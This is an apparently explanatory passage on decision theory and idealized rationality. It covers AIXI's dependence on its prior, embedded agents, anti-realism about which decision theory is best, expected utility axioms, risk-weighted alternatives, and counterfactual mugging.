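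Even with *E* and *U* fixed, an ideal agent function may not exist. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that many units of utility, no choice is best, because the next number up is always better. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* recommends that anyone who wants to assume a perfectly rational agent first prove that one exists for the relevant class of problems. The proof is easy if there are finitely many options, each with a definite and finite utility, but it may be difficult or impossible in other cases.

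### AIXI, an ideal for every computable environment

A designer who uses Russell and Subramanian's definition has to know the environment well enough to assign probabilities. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to remove this requirement with AIXI, an idealized agent he introduced in 2000. He developed the theory in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI is meant to be ideal in every environment a computer could simulate.

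At each step, AIXI performs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed lifetime. AIXI doesn't know how the environment works, so it considers every program *q* that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. Hutter took it from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s.

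A policy *π* specifies what to do after every possible history. Let *R*(*π*, *q*) be the total reward that *π* would collect if *q* were the environment. AIXI follows the policy that maximizes

*U*(*π*) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ × *R*(*π*, *q*)

where the sum runs over all programs *q* and *n* is the length of each. Hutter writes this out one step at a time. At each step, AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way until the end of its lifetime.

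For example, suppose that only two programs fit the agent's experience so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 8/9. Suppose also that the agent has one action left, and that going left earns 1 only under the shorter program while going right earns 5 only under the longer one. The expected reward is about 0.89 for left and 0.56 for right, so AIXI goes left. It would go right if the reward for doing so under the longer program were greater than 8.

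No machine can run AIXI, because no algorithm can find and weigh all the programs that fit a given history. So the theory drops the machine *M* from Russell and Subramanian's definition, keeps reward as the measure of success, and replaces a particular environment *E* with a weighted collection of all computable environments. Hutter hoped engineers could use AIXI as a standard for judging practical systems. Ngo excludes such "brute force" approaches when he talks about simple and powerful theories of intelligence, for the same reason that he doesn't think of physics as a simple and powerful description of biology. AIXI's formula is short because it refers to every possible program and relies on an infinite search.

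### How much depends on the prior

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a different language, the first program in the example might be 13 bits long and the second 10. AIXI would then value left at about 0.11 and right at about 4.44, so it would go right.

For prediction, the choice of language hardly matters in the long run. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the language changes the weights by a limited factor, which enough data will overcome. Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the same does not hold for choices, because an agent's choices determine which data it gets.

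Their clearest example is a prior that makes AIXI dogmatic. For any policy that a computer could carry out, even one as foolish as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives very short descriptions to environments in which any departure from the policy leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. AIXI with this language follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from doing so.

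Suppose doing nothing earns 0.1 per step, 1,000 steps remain, and the agent is 99.9% confident that any other action leads to hell. It assigns the remaining 0.1% to a world where acting earns 1 per step. The expected reward is then 100 for doing nothing and 1 for acting. In fact there is no hell, and acting would have earned 1,000. The agent never discovers this, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while it does nothing. It has weighed all the evidence correctly and maximized expected reward at every step.

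The result also undermines a way of ranking agents. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by the sum that AIXI maximizes, so AIXI is guaranteed the highest possible score, but only if the test and the agent use the same language. Leike and Hutter show that for any version of AIXI, there is a language in which its score is as close as you like to the lowest possible. They describe the measure as entirely subjective.

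A weaker claim, which needs no weights, is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had shown that this is true, but Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing. Suppose that a rival does better than a policy *π* in some environment. The two must act differently after some shared history. Another computable environment produces the same history up to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as *π* does and nothing to an agent that acts as the rival does. Since any such rival does worse than *π* in some environment, *π* is Pareto optimal.

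This is an important improvement on the argument from punished theories. The examiner in that argument had to look inside the agent to see which theory it used. The environment in this proof responds only to what the agent does, so it would pass the second half of the fairness test, which requires outcomes to depend on behavior alone. It fails the first half, which requires accurate beliefs, because an agent that knew it was in this environment would perform the rewarded action. The claim that a theory does best in all fair problems is therefore about agents that already know what kind of world they are in. Agents that have to find out need a prior, and no policy is best for all of them.

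An agent could protect itself against a bad prior by exploring more. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its choices eventually become about as good as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, but some policies that explore more are. However, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021) that, given an assumption about the true environment, an asymptotically optimal agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. To be sure of learning the best policy in every environment, it has to keep trying things whose results it doesn't know, including things that could destroy it. A more cautious agent, however, may never discover a better life. Choosing between them requires knowing how dangerous the environment is,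 which the universal theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but they call it a relative theory because it depends on the choice of language. Most of the languages that cause trouble in their proofs are contrived, so an ordinary programming language might work well enough. But "ordinary" here means suited to the world we live in, so choosing such a language puts information about the environment back into the theory.

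### Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI also stands outside its environment and affects it only through its actions, a limitation that matters for the puzzles about predictors and twins. Every environment it considers is computable, but AIXI is not, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another agent like it. It also cannot represent the possibility of something in the world damaging the machinery that does its reasoning.

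In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter try to prove which of the usual complaints about AIXI as a model of an agent inside its world are justified. They concentrate on a variant that applies Solomonoff's method to its own actions as well as its observations. In the original theory, actions are inputs to the programs that AIXI considers, so AIXI learns nothing about which program is the true one merely from performing an action. In the variant, the programs also predict the agent's actions, so those actions are evidence about the kind of world it is in.

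Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, build on the same idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents predict both their observations and their own actions, and are uncertain about themselves as well as about the rest of the universe. When such an agent meets another running a similar algorithm, it can learn about the other from its own choice. Meulemans and colleagues show that this lets agents cooperate in ways that the older kind cannot, and that agents with a universal prior can form consistent predictions of one another.

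A universal agent can treat its own actions as inputs, which closely resembles CDT, or predict them, which closely resembles EDT. A designer has to choose between the two before writing down the agent's formula, and which works better depends on the environment. Self-prediction helps when the world contains many similar agents who benefit from cooperating. It can also be a problem, because an agent that predicts itself with near certainty has little basis for estimating what would happen if it acted differently.

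## The view that there is no fact about which theory is best

Once we specify an environment, a goal and a machine, we can rank decision theories only if "better" has a definite meaning. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a forum essay, argues that it doesn't. The obvious definition is that one theory is better than another if the choices it recommends lead to better outcomes for the agent. The essay grants that this works in everyday life, but argues that in the problems that divide the theories, the definition splits into several, and different theories win under different ones. On this view, arguing about the best decision theory is like arguing about the best programming language, where the answer depends on the job, rather than about the structure of benzene, where chemists were looking for a fact.

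### Eight meanings of "better"

An agent does whatever its programming and the laws of physics lead it to do. To compare theories, we have to compare it with other agents or imagine that something about it had been different. The essay lists eight ways in which theory X might be better than theory Y:

1. If a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, doing what X recommends would turn out better than doing what Y recommends.
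2. Actual agents who more often choose what X recommends do better than those who more often choose what Y recommends.
3. Actual agents who adopt and apply X do better than those who adopt and apply Y.
4. If a miracle intervened at the point when the agent acquired its make-up, a make-up whose choices fit X would do better than one whose choices fit Y.
5. Given the same early miracle, a make-up that applies X would do better than one that applies Y.
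6. Agents whose programming inclines them to adopt X when they think about it do better than agents inclined to adopt Y.
7. Programmers who write agents that prefer X's choice produce more successful agents than programmers who write agents that prefer Y's.
8. Programmers who themselves accept X produce more successful agents than programmers who accept Y.

We can apply the first meaning to Newcomb's problem by imagining that a miracle makes a hundred agents take both boxes when they were about to take only one. Each leaves with $1,000 more, as in Greene's experiment on acts, so CDT wins. The predictor is wrong about 99 of the hundred, but this is consistent with her record, because she was predicting what the agents' make-up would lead them to do without a miracle.

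The second meaning compares what people took home according to what they actually chose, without any miracles. On this comparison, EDT wins by $979,000. The essayist calls this "essentially the definition of EDT".

Under the fourth meaning, the miracle happens earlier. If the predictor examines the agent after the miracle, she examines its altered make-up, and one-boxing is again better by $979,000. But if she made her forecast before the agent existed, perhaps by studying its parents, the miracle comes too late to affect box B, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

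The second and fourth meanings lead to the same answer when the forecast comes after the miracle, but to different answers in the smoking lesion case. Abstainers live longer on average, but a miracle that changed only how someone chooses would not affect the lesion.

| How we compare | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Theory that gives both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle at the moment of choice | Two boxes | Smoke | CDT |
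| Actual agents, sorted by choice | One box | Don't smoke | EDT |
| Miracle in the agent's make-up, before any forecast | One box | Smoke | FDT |

Greene's experimenter faces much the same decision when she chooses which variable to change. Greene argues for one answer, but the essayist thinks the answer depends on what we want a theory for.

The list could easily be longer. With transparent boxes, for example, the second meaning no longer favors EDT. EDT recommends taking everything, and people who do that end up with far less on average than people who leave the $1,000. We get EDT's answer only if we compare people who saw the same contents in the boxes, and the second meaning doesn't specify whether to do so.

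The result can also change when we consider the programmer instead of the agent. CDT does $979,000 worse than EDT in the classic problem under the third meaning, but the two can tie under the eighth. This is because programmers who accept either theory have reason to write a one-boxing program if they know the predictor will examine it.

Garfinkel's comparison of the twins' algorithms shows a further ambiguity in the fourth meaning. Defecting does better if we imagine changing only one player's algorithm, but cooperating does better if we imagine changing both.

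The players may already know exactly how their algorithms came to match, and no further information about the world would settle whether to imagine the second algorithm changing along with the first. This may therefore not be ordinary uncertainty. If it were, the players could assign a probability *m* to the second algorithm changing too, and compare average payoffs. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both currently defect, switching to cooperation is worth 3*m* on average and continuing to defect is worth 1, so switching is better whenever *m* is above one-third. The threshold for cooperation is the same if both start out cooperating.

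### Whether intuition can choose among the meanings

Many people think they don't need these distinctions. They imagine Newcomb's problem, see who gets what, and find it obvious which theory is better. The essayist replies with the case of someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" matches CDT in every other case, but here it recommends that she float gently to the ground. Floating would be much better than falling, but this doesn't count in the theory's favor, because she cannot choose to float. The essayist thinks Newcomb's problem is similar, because we are supposed to treat the agent's choice as free while assuming that the agent is so predictable that one of the two choices is physically impossible.

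The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the falling woman would hit the ground whatever she decided, whereas the agent would take both boxes if it decided to. One reader made the related point that although a self-driving car's code determines what it does, the car decides by running that code, and its decisions affect the world outside it. Another reader said that floating is the right choice for anyone who can float, such as someone who remembers that she is wearing flying boots. The example therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with the choice in Newcomb's problem. The essayist's main argument doesn't depend on the example, though, because the list of meanings is enough to show that "what would happen if the agent took both boxes" has more than one reading.

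The essayist thinks that once we choose a meaning for "better", there is nothing left to debate. On the first meaning, CDT is the better theory by definition. The essayist presents this view as a strong presumption, not a proof. Someone might discover that every competent speaker of English has had one precise standard in mind, but that would be a discovery about English and would reveal little about the rest of the world.

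### Garfinkel's argument from anti-realism

Garfinkel argues in *Realism and Rationality* that if normative realism is false, no decision theory is correct. Normative realism is the view that there are facts about what people should do or believe. The two main groups of anti-realists are error theorists, who think all claims about what someone should do are false, and non-cognitivists, who think such claims typically express attitudes, somewhat as a cheer does, and so are neither true nor false.

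Philosophers who defend CDT as a standard of right choice are making a claim about what agents should do. If error theorists are right, this claim is false, and so are the corresponding claims for EDT and FDT. If non-cognitivists are right, none of these claims can be true or false. In either case, someone who says she is 80% confident that CDT is correct is confident of something that cannot be true.

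Garfinkel was puzzled by people who reject the idea of "shoulds" but argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and FDT is correct. They reminded him of an atheist who eagerly follows theological debates about which god is the true one. He doesn't quite call himself a realist, but he admits that he tends to reason like one.

He is partly puzzled about what the two sides could be disagreeing about. In a later comment, he asks three questions about Newcomb's problem. How much will the agent probably receive, given that it takes one box? Would it get more if it took both boxes and their contents stayed the same? Would it get more if it had been born a two-boxer? Nearly everyone answers "a million dollars", "yes" and "no". These questions closely match the second, first and fourth meanings of "better". If they cover all the facts of the case, causal and evidential theorists have no factual disagreement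 left.

One could try to give them something factual to disagree about by defining "she should do it" as "it maximizes her expected utility". Garfinkel rejects such definitions because of an objection he takes from Derek Parfit. In his example, a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain is offered a year of certain torture in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The chance of pleasure is worth one year of pleasure on average, which exactly cancels the torture, so the lollipop makes the expected value slightly positive. One decision theorist thinks he should accept. Another, who thinks it rational to avoid large risks, thinks he should refuse. Under this definition, the first theorist's claim is trivially true and the second's is trivially false, yet they seem to have a real disagreement.

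Garfinkel takes the objections to realism just as seriously. He finds the philosopher Sharon Street's argument from evolution especially hard to answer. Our brains evolved by natural selection, which could not have selected directly for accurate beliefs about what we should do. Even if there are normative facts, it is hard to explain why our intuitions would match them. This is a serious problem for anyone seeking the one correct standard, because the arguments about the Bomb case and about self-effacing theories ultimately rely on intuition.

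Parfit pointed out that if anti-realism is true and there are no facts about what anyone should believe, it cannot be true that anyone should believe anti-realism. But he allowed that a skeptical argument might succeed even if it undermined itself.

### "Should" as shorthand

Some of Garfinkel's readers thought he was taking the word "should" too literally. One compared such uses of "should" to a physicist's remark that two things happened at the same time. Everyone understands the physicist to mean "at about the same time, for someone on the surface of the Earth", so nobody accuses her of forgetting relativity. Similarly, on this reader's view, "you should update your beliefs by Bayes's rule" is short for a claim that this procedure produces the most accurate beliefs and an assumption that accurate beliefs are good for the listener.

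Another reader distinguished two claims about Bayesian reasoning. The first is that, with unlimited computing power, it works better than other methods for any goal that depends on understanding the world. The second is that people should reason this way whatever their goals are. Only the second requires normative realism. The reader added that realism about rationality, the outlook Ngo described, is roughly the first claim and a few others like it. If so, someone can share that outlook and still be an anti-realist about what people should do.

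Garfinkel answered with an imaginary conversation. Alice says that meat is the most effective source of protein, so anyone who wants protein should eat meat. Bob replies that people shouldn't eat meat however much they want protein. Bob's reply makes sense as a disagreement with Alice's conclusion, which it wouldn't if her conclusion merely repeated her premise. Garfinkel therefore thinks her conclusion is a normative claim.

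The reader responded that "should" can carry an unspoken assumption about the listener's other goals. Jumping off a cliff without a parachute is a quick way to feel excited, but it is false that anyone who wants excitement should do it, because most people also want to live. Both claims are about results, and they differ only in which goals they take into account.

Reading "should" as shorthand is probably right for most ordinary advice. "You should turn left here if you want to get to the bakery" is a claim about where the bakery is. Newcomb's problem is harder to treat this way. A causal theorist agrees that one-boxers end up richer, but she still says the agent should take both boxes. If her "should" is short for a claim about what the act causes, and the evidentialist's is short for a claim about what the act is evidence for, then both claims are true and they don't disagree. *Decision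 Theory Anti-realism* also concludes that the shorthand reading preserves everyone's calculations but leaves nothing to argue about.

### Chemistry and computation

Jessica, a reader of the essay, proposed a different comparison with chemistry. Before the discovery of elements and molecules, people had many ways of thinking about materials, including the four classical elements, alchemy, and the working knowledge of cooks, distillers and metalworkers. Each was useful for some purposes, and it might have seemed that none could be the best. Modern chemistry turned out to be far more accurate and useful than any of them. Jessica thinks that decision theory has already had similar breakthroughs, including probability theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and the Nash equilibrium. Because the field is still confused and has recently made a lot of progress, Jessica expects more breakthroughs.

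This is a good reason not to infer too much from the present confusion. Someone may yet explain exactly what would follow if a function returned a different output, and that might show that some of the eight meanings make no sense. But chemistry was better than alchemy partly because it predicted how materials behave, whereas causal and evidential theorists, as Garfinkel points out, already agree about how any given agent will behave.

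A later commenter on the essay thought that Jessica's comparison fits only people who want decision theory to help them build useful agents or make good predictions. In most discussions, people seem to be looking for a fact about rationality, as when they argue that EDT gives us reason to cooperate with beings in other parts of the multiverse. More useful concepts would not necessarily reveal such a fact.

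The essayist also compared decision theories to formal models of computation, such as Turing machines and register machines. People use whichever model suits the question, and nobody asks which is the true one. A reader called Guy replied that computer scientists do rank these models by power. A Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can do everything a finite automaton can. It can also check whether a string of opening brackets of any length is followed by the same number of closing ones, which a finite automaton cannot do because its memory is fixed. Register machines with unlimited memory can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Guy expects decision theories to form a similar partial ordering, with some simply better than others for anyone who can implement them.

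The later commenter asked what "better" would mean here. Computer scientists can rank models because they agree on a measure, the set of problems each model can solve. We could rank one decision theory above another if its followers do at least as well on every problem in some class and better on at least one. But "do at least as well" can have any of the eight meanings. CDT ranks above EDT under the first meaning and below it under the second, at least in the classic puzzles.

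Rankings that disagree about which theory is best can still agree about which theories are bad. For example, under all eight meanings, choosing the option that comes first alphabetically is a poor way to make ordinary decisions. One of Garfinkel's readers makes a similar point about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining ranked votes can satisfy a short list of desirable properties all at once, but some voting systems are still better than others.

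### Positions in between

The same reader suggests that "should" covers several things that usually go together, as "north" does. A compass needle normally points close enough to true north for practical purposes, but in Greenland the magnetic and geographic poles lie in noticeably different directions, and in space there is no north at all. We can still use the word, but sometimes we have to specify which north we mean. The reader identifies this position with "pluralistic moral reductionism", a view about moral language that the writer Luke Muehlhauser has defended.

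A pluralist of this kind can say that CDT correctly identifies the act with the best effects, that EDT correctly identifies the act that is the best news, and that there is no further fact about which act is rational. Nozick instead proposes that both principles have authority and that an agent should weigh them against each other. His weights would have to measure something, and the pluralist thinks there is nothing further for them to measure.

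Garfinkel agrees that pluralism is correct if there are no irreducible facts about what people should do, but he also explains why it can seem incomplete. Someone choosing between two careers could know how happy each would make her, how many people she could help and how her parents would react, and still ask what she should do. An agent facing Newcomb's problem can also know what each choice would cause and what it would be evidence for, and still have to choose. The pluralist can reply that there is nothing left to discover, so the agent only needs to consult what it cares about. Realists will think this reply avoids the question of what the agent should do, while anti-realists will think no such question remains once the agent knows these facts.

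People who deny that any decision theory is correct can still have reasons to study the subject. One of Garfinkel's readers, a self-described anti-realist, finds decision theory rewarding because it clarifies how causation does or doesn't matter to what people want from their choices. The reader also thinks philosophers can make a lot of progress by drawing useful distinctions, without taking a position on what anyone should do. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about a debate among AI safety researchers, quotes a similar defense of MIRI's research. The hope is that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning will make advanced AI systems easier to understand in a general way. This could happen even if no theory is the correct standard of choice.

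The debate on the wiki page started from Ngo's contrast between momentum and fitness, but the participants could not agree on what the disagreement was. Two of them, Rohin Shah and Abram Demski, settled on the question of how precise a theory of rationality can be. Some theories are precise enough to support several layers of further work. For instance, a programmer can write a web browser without thinking about transistors because each layer in between behaves almost exactly as described. A rougher theory might describe something real and still be a poor foundation, because its errors would accumulate from one layer to the next.

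The page reconstructs Shah's doubts as an argument with three premises:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality for agents that are part of their world.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three premises are true, such theories will be of little use to people who build advanced AI. The page suggests that Demski may reject the third premise, while Yudkowsky and Soares are more likely to reject the first. Demski thinks that learning to build agents from the ground up would also help people predict systems built in other ways, though only roughly. The page therefore discusses a fourth premise, that even a precise theory is hard to scale up when people apply it to systems they did not build with it. This premise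 alone would be enough to support Shah's conclusion. According to the page, Ngo may doubt that a mathematical theory of rationality exists, whereas Shah seems to doubt only that one would help make AI safe.

Neither doubt is about whether a theory is correct as a standard of choice. One of Garfinkel's readers imagines that there is one true theory of physics and using it is the correct way to model the universe. Even then, it wouldn't follow that anyone should want to model the universe correctly. Similarly, a theory of rationality might be as exact as the formula for momentum, and an anti-realist could use it without believing that anyone should follow its recommendations.

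## How much a utility function settles

Someone who denies that one decision theory is correct for everybody can still hope that one is best for any given utility function. The agent would supply its utilities, and the ideal theory would determine what it should do. This works only if fixing the utilities also fixes everything else the answer depends on.

### What the utilities record

Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries, options that lead to each of several outcomes with a known probability. They imposed four conditions, or axioms:

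1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes *B* at least as much as *A*, and *C* at least as much as *B*, it likes *C* at least as much as *A*.
3. Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C* in the agent's ranking, the agent likes some lottery between *A* and *C* exactly as much as *B*.
4. Independence: if the agent likes *B* at least as much as *A*, it also likes a chance *p* of *B*, with *C* otherwise, at least as much as a chance *p* of *A*, with *C* otherwise.

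Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four of their axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to find utilities using the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If she likes Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. On a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

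The 0.75 summarizes a preference she already had. If her preferences obey the axioms, she already maximizes expected utility, whether or not she has heard of it, so advising her to do so is redundant. If they violate the axioms, she has no utility function whose expected value she could maximize. The useful advice is therefore to have preferences that obey the axioms, and some people doubt even that. Many say that no chance of winning $10 could justify any risk of death, which would violate continuity, but the same people would accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

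The theorem also takes lotteries as given. It doesn't determine whether taking one box in Newcomb's problem amounts to a 99% chance of a million dollars, so followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can share a utility function and still choose differently.

### Outcomes that include the whole history

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what counts as an outcome, and Rohin Shah has used this freedom to argue that maximizing expected utility can be an empty requirement. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does, then any behavior maximizes expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to the histories in which the agent behaves in exactly that way and 0 to all the others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximizes expected utility under such a function.

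Ronny Fernandez restates the argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is directed at a goal, so an agent can maximize a utility function without having goals in the ordinary sense. Fernandez thinks this argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between the axioms and the pursuit of goals.

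The construction works because it uses only what the agent actually does, not how it would choose between lotteries. Continuity and independence are conditions on those choices, and someone who watches a single history can't tell whether an agent satisfies them. An observer who knew how the agent would choose in every possible situation might well find that it violates the axioms. Shah accepts that expected utility has content for an agent whose behavior we know in this much detail.

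Even then, we can excuse choices that look like mistakes by describing their outcomes generously. Suppose a man buys a used sedan for $10,000 on Monday. On Tuesday he trades it and $5 for a motorcycle, on Wednesday he trades the motorcycle and $5 for a sports car, and on Thursday he sells the sports car for $9,995. He has lost $15 and has no vehicle. But he has also driven three vehicles in four days, and he may think that was worth $15.

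An agent may also value its own way of deciding. A follower of CDT who faces Newcomb's problem might value being someone who leaves money behind as much as she values $1,500. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, taking one box is worth (*q* × 1,000,000) + 1,500 to her, and taking both is worth (*q* × 1,000,000) + 1,000. She therefore takes one box, as a follower of EDT would. If utilities can attach to ways of choosing, we can adjust those utilities to make almost any decision theory recommend the same choices as another.

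The philosopher John Broome proposes that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. Suppose a buyer compares cars *A* and *B* by speed, *B* and *C* by safety, and *A* and *C* by beauty, and ends up preferring *B* to *A*, *C* to *B* and *A* to *C*. Broome holds that the value of a fully described car doesn't depend on which other car it is compared with. If the comparison changes something the buyer can reasonably care about, the description of the outcome should include that change. If it doesn't, her preferences violate transitivity and she should revise them.

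Broome's rule lets the axioms exclude some preferences, but it requires a judgment about which concerns are rational, and expected utility theory was supposed to leave that to the agent. Anyone who hoped to derive the best decision theory from the utility function alone also needs a theory of what a utility function may contain. Other theorists, including Francesco Guala, accept that a suitable description can make any preferences fit the axioms. They use expected utility to organize an account of what an agent believes and wants. This is consistent, but it gives up expected utility as an ideal that an agent could try, and might fail, to meet.

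### Attitudes to risk

Even if we avoid these difficulties by using sums of money as outcomes, a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in the early 1950s still causes problems. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
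| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 because they don't want to risk a guaranteed $2,400 for an extra $100. They also prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of $0 is 0, preferring Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 implies that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500), and preferring Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 implies the opposite. The preferences violate independence, since the last column is the same within each pair and so should make no difference.

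Lara Buchak developed a theory in 2013 that permits both preferences. Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement. Expected utility theory weights an improvement by the probability *p* of doing at least that well. Buchak weights it by *r*(*p*), where *r* is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. For a gamble with two outcomes, the rule is:

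Value = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × (*u*(better) − *u*(worse))

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious. An even chance of 100 or 0 is then worth 0.25 × 100, or 25, compared with 50 by expected utility. Offered a sure 40 instead, a follower of Buchak's rule takes it and an expected utility maximizer takes the gamble, though they assign the same utilities to 0, 40 and 100.

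To apply the rule to Allais's choices, let the utilities of $0, $2,400 and $2,500 be 0, 10 and 11, and keep *r*(*p*) = *p*². The value of Lottery 1 is (0.99² × 10) + (0.33² × 1), or about 9.91.

| | Expected utility | Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 10.23 | 9.91 |
| Lottery 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Lottery 3 | 3.63 | 1.20 |
| Lottery 4 | 3.40 | 1.16 |

Expected utility theory recommends Lotteries 1 and 3 to someone with these utilities, while Buchak's rule recommends Lotteries 2 and 3, the common pattern.

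Defenders of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes. Someone who wins nothing in Lottery 1 knows she could have had $2,400 for certain, so her $0 comes with a regret that the other $0 outcomes lack. With the utilities above, Lottery 2 has the higher expected utility if this regret lowers her utility by more than 23, which is over twice the value of the $2,400. By Broome's rule, we may add the regret only if it is rational to care about it, and a critic may doubt that it is rational to care this much.

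They can also question whether the two agents share a utility function. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, an agent who prefers a sure 40 to an even chance of 100 or 0 must place the sure outcome more than halfway up its scale, so 40 was the wrong number for it. Utilities measured this way already include the agent's attitude to risk, so two agents with the same utilities cannot disagree about a gamble. Buchak instead replaces Savage's version of the independence axiom with a weaker condition and proves that an agent who satisfies her axioms acts as if it were following her rule. Her method separates how much the agent wants each outcome from how it feels about risk.

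The claim that expected utility theory is ideal relative to a utility function is ambiguous. If the utilities come from choices among gambles that obey the four axioms, the claim is true by construction. If they measure how much the agent wants each outcome when there is no risk, the claim is substantive, and its defenders have to explain why an agent should be indifferent to risk itself.

Someone who rejects expected utility need not accept Buchak's rule either. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², her agent is indifferent between a sure 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. If a coin toss decides which of the two it gets, it values the combined gamble at only 18.75, because it has a 3/4 chance of at least 25 and a 1/4 chance of 100. It may seem odd to dislike a random choice between two equally good things. In 2024, Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson defended a rival theory that allows for attitudes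 to risk without this result.

A stranger example comes from Robert (2024), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, who starts from standard utilities and scores each option against its competitors. In each possible state of the world, one subtracts the utility of the best alternative from the utility of the option, and then averages the differences. With two options this agrees with expected utility, but with three it may not. Suppose a fair coin determines the payoffs:

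| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Robert's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Option B | 6 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Option C | 0 | 6 | 3 | −5 |

Robert's formula favors A. But if we remove C, which is never better than B, the scores become −1 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Most people would count this against the formula because they think a useless option shouldn't affect the choice between the others. But they can't find that principle by inspecting the utilities in the table.

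### Counterfactual mugging

A utility function also leaves open what an agent should do with new information. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns these rules at the same time as learning that the coin has landed tails.

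Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100), or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying loses $100. An updateless agent still pays because it follows the policy that looked best in advance, while an agent that acts on everything it now knows refuses. Both may value every dollar equally and maximize expected utility by their own calculations.

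Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that the difference reflects the agents' values. On one reading, an agent that pays still cares about the possibility in which the coin landed heads. If a dollar there matters *k* times as much to it as a dollar here, it pays when *k* is above 1%, because *k* × $10,000 is then more than $100. An agent that cares only about the possibility it is in has a *k* of 0 and refuses. On this view neither agent has made an error, just as it isn't an error for a person to give to distant strangers or to give only to her neighbors.

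The opposing view is that this is a matter of rationality. Supporters and critics of updateless choice disagree about the payment for the same reasons as in the Bomb case, but both expect a decision theory to give the right answer for agents with the same values.

Christiano's suggestion would explain why neither side can find a mistake in the other's arithmetic. But before the toss, an agent with a *k* of 0 would also choose the policy of paying, and would bind itself to pay, because it doesn't yet know which possibility is real. When the coin lands tails, it abandons a plan it approved of, even though it foresaw this case when it made the plan. Those who think rationality is at issue can ask whether this is a defect, and pointing to the agent's values doesn't answer that question.

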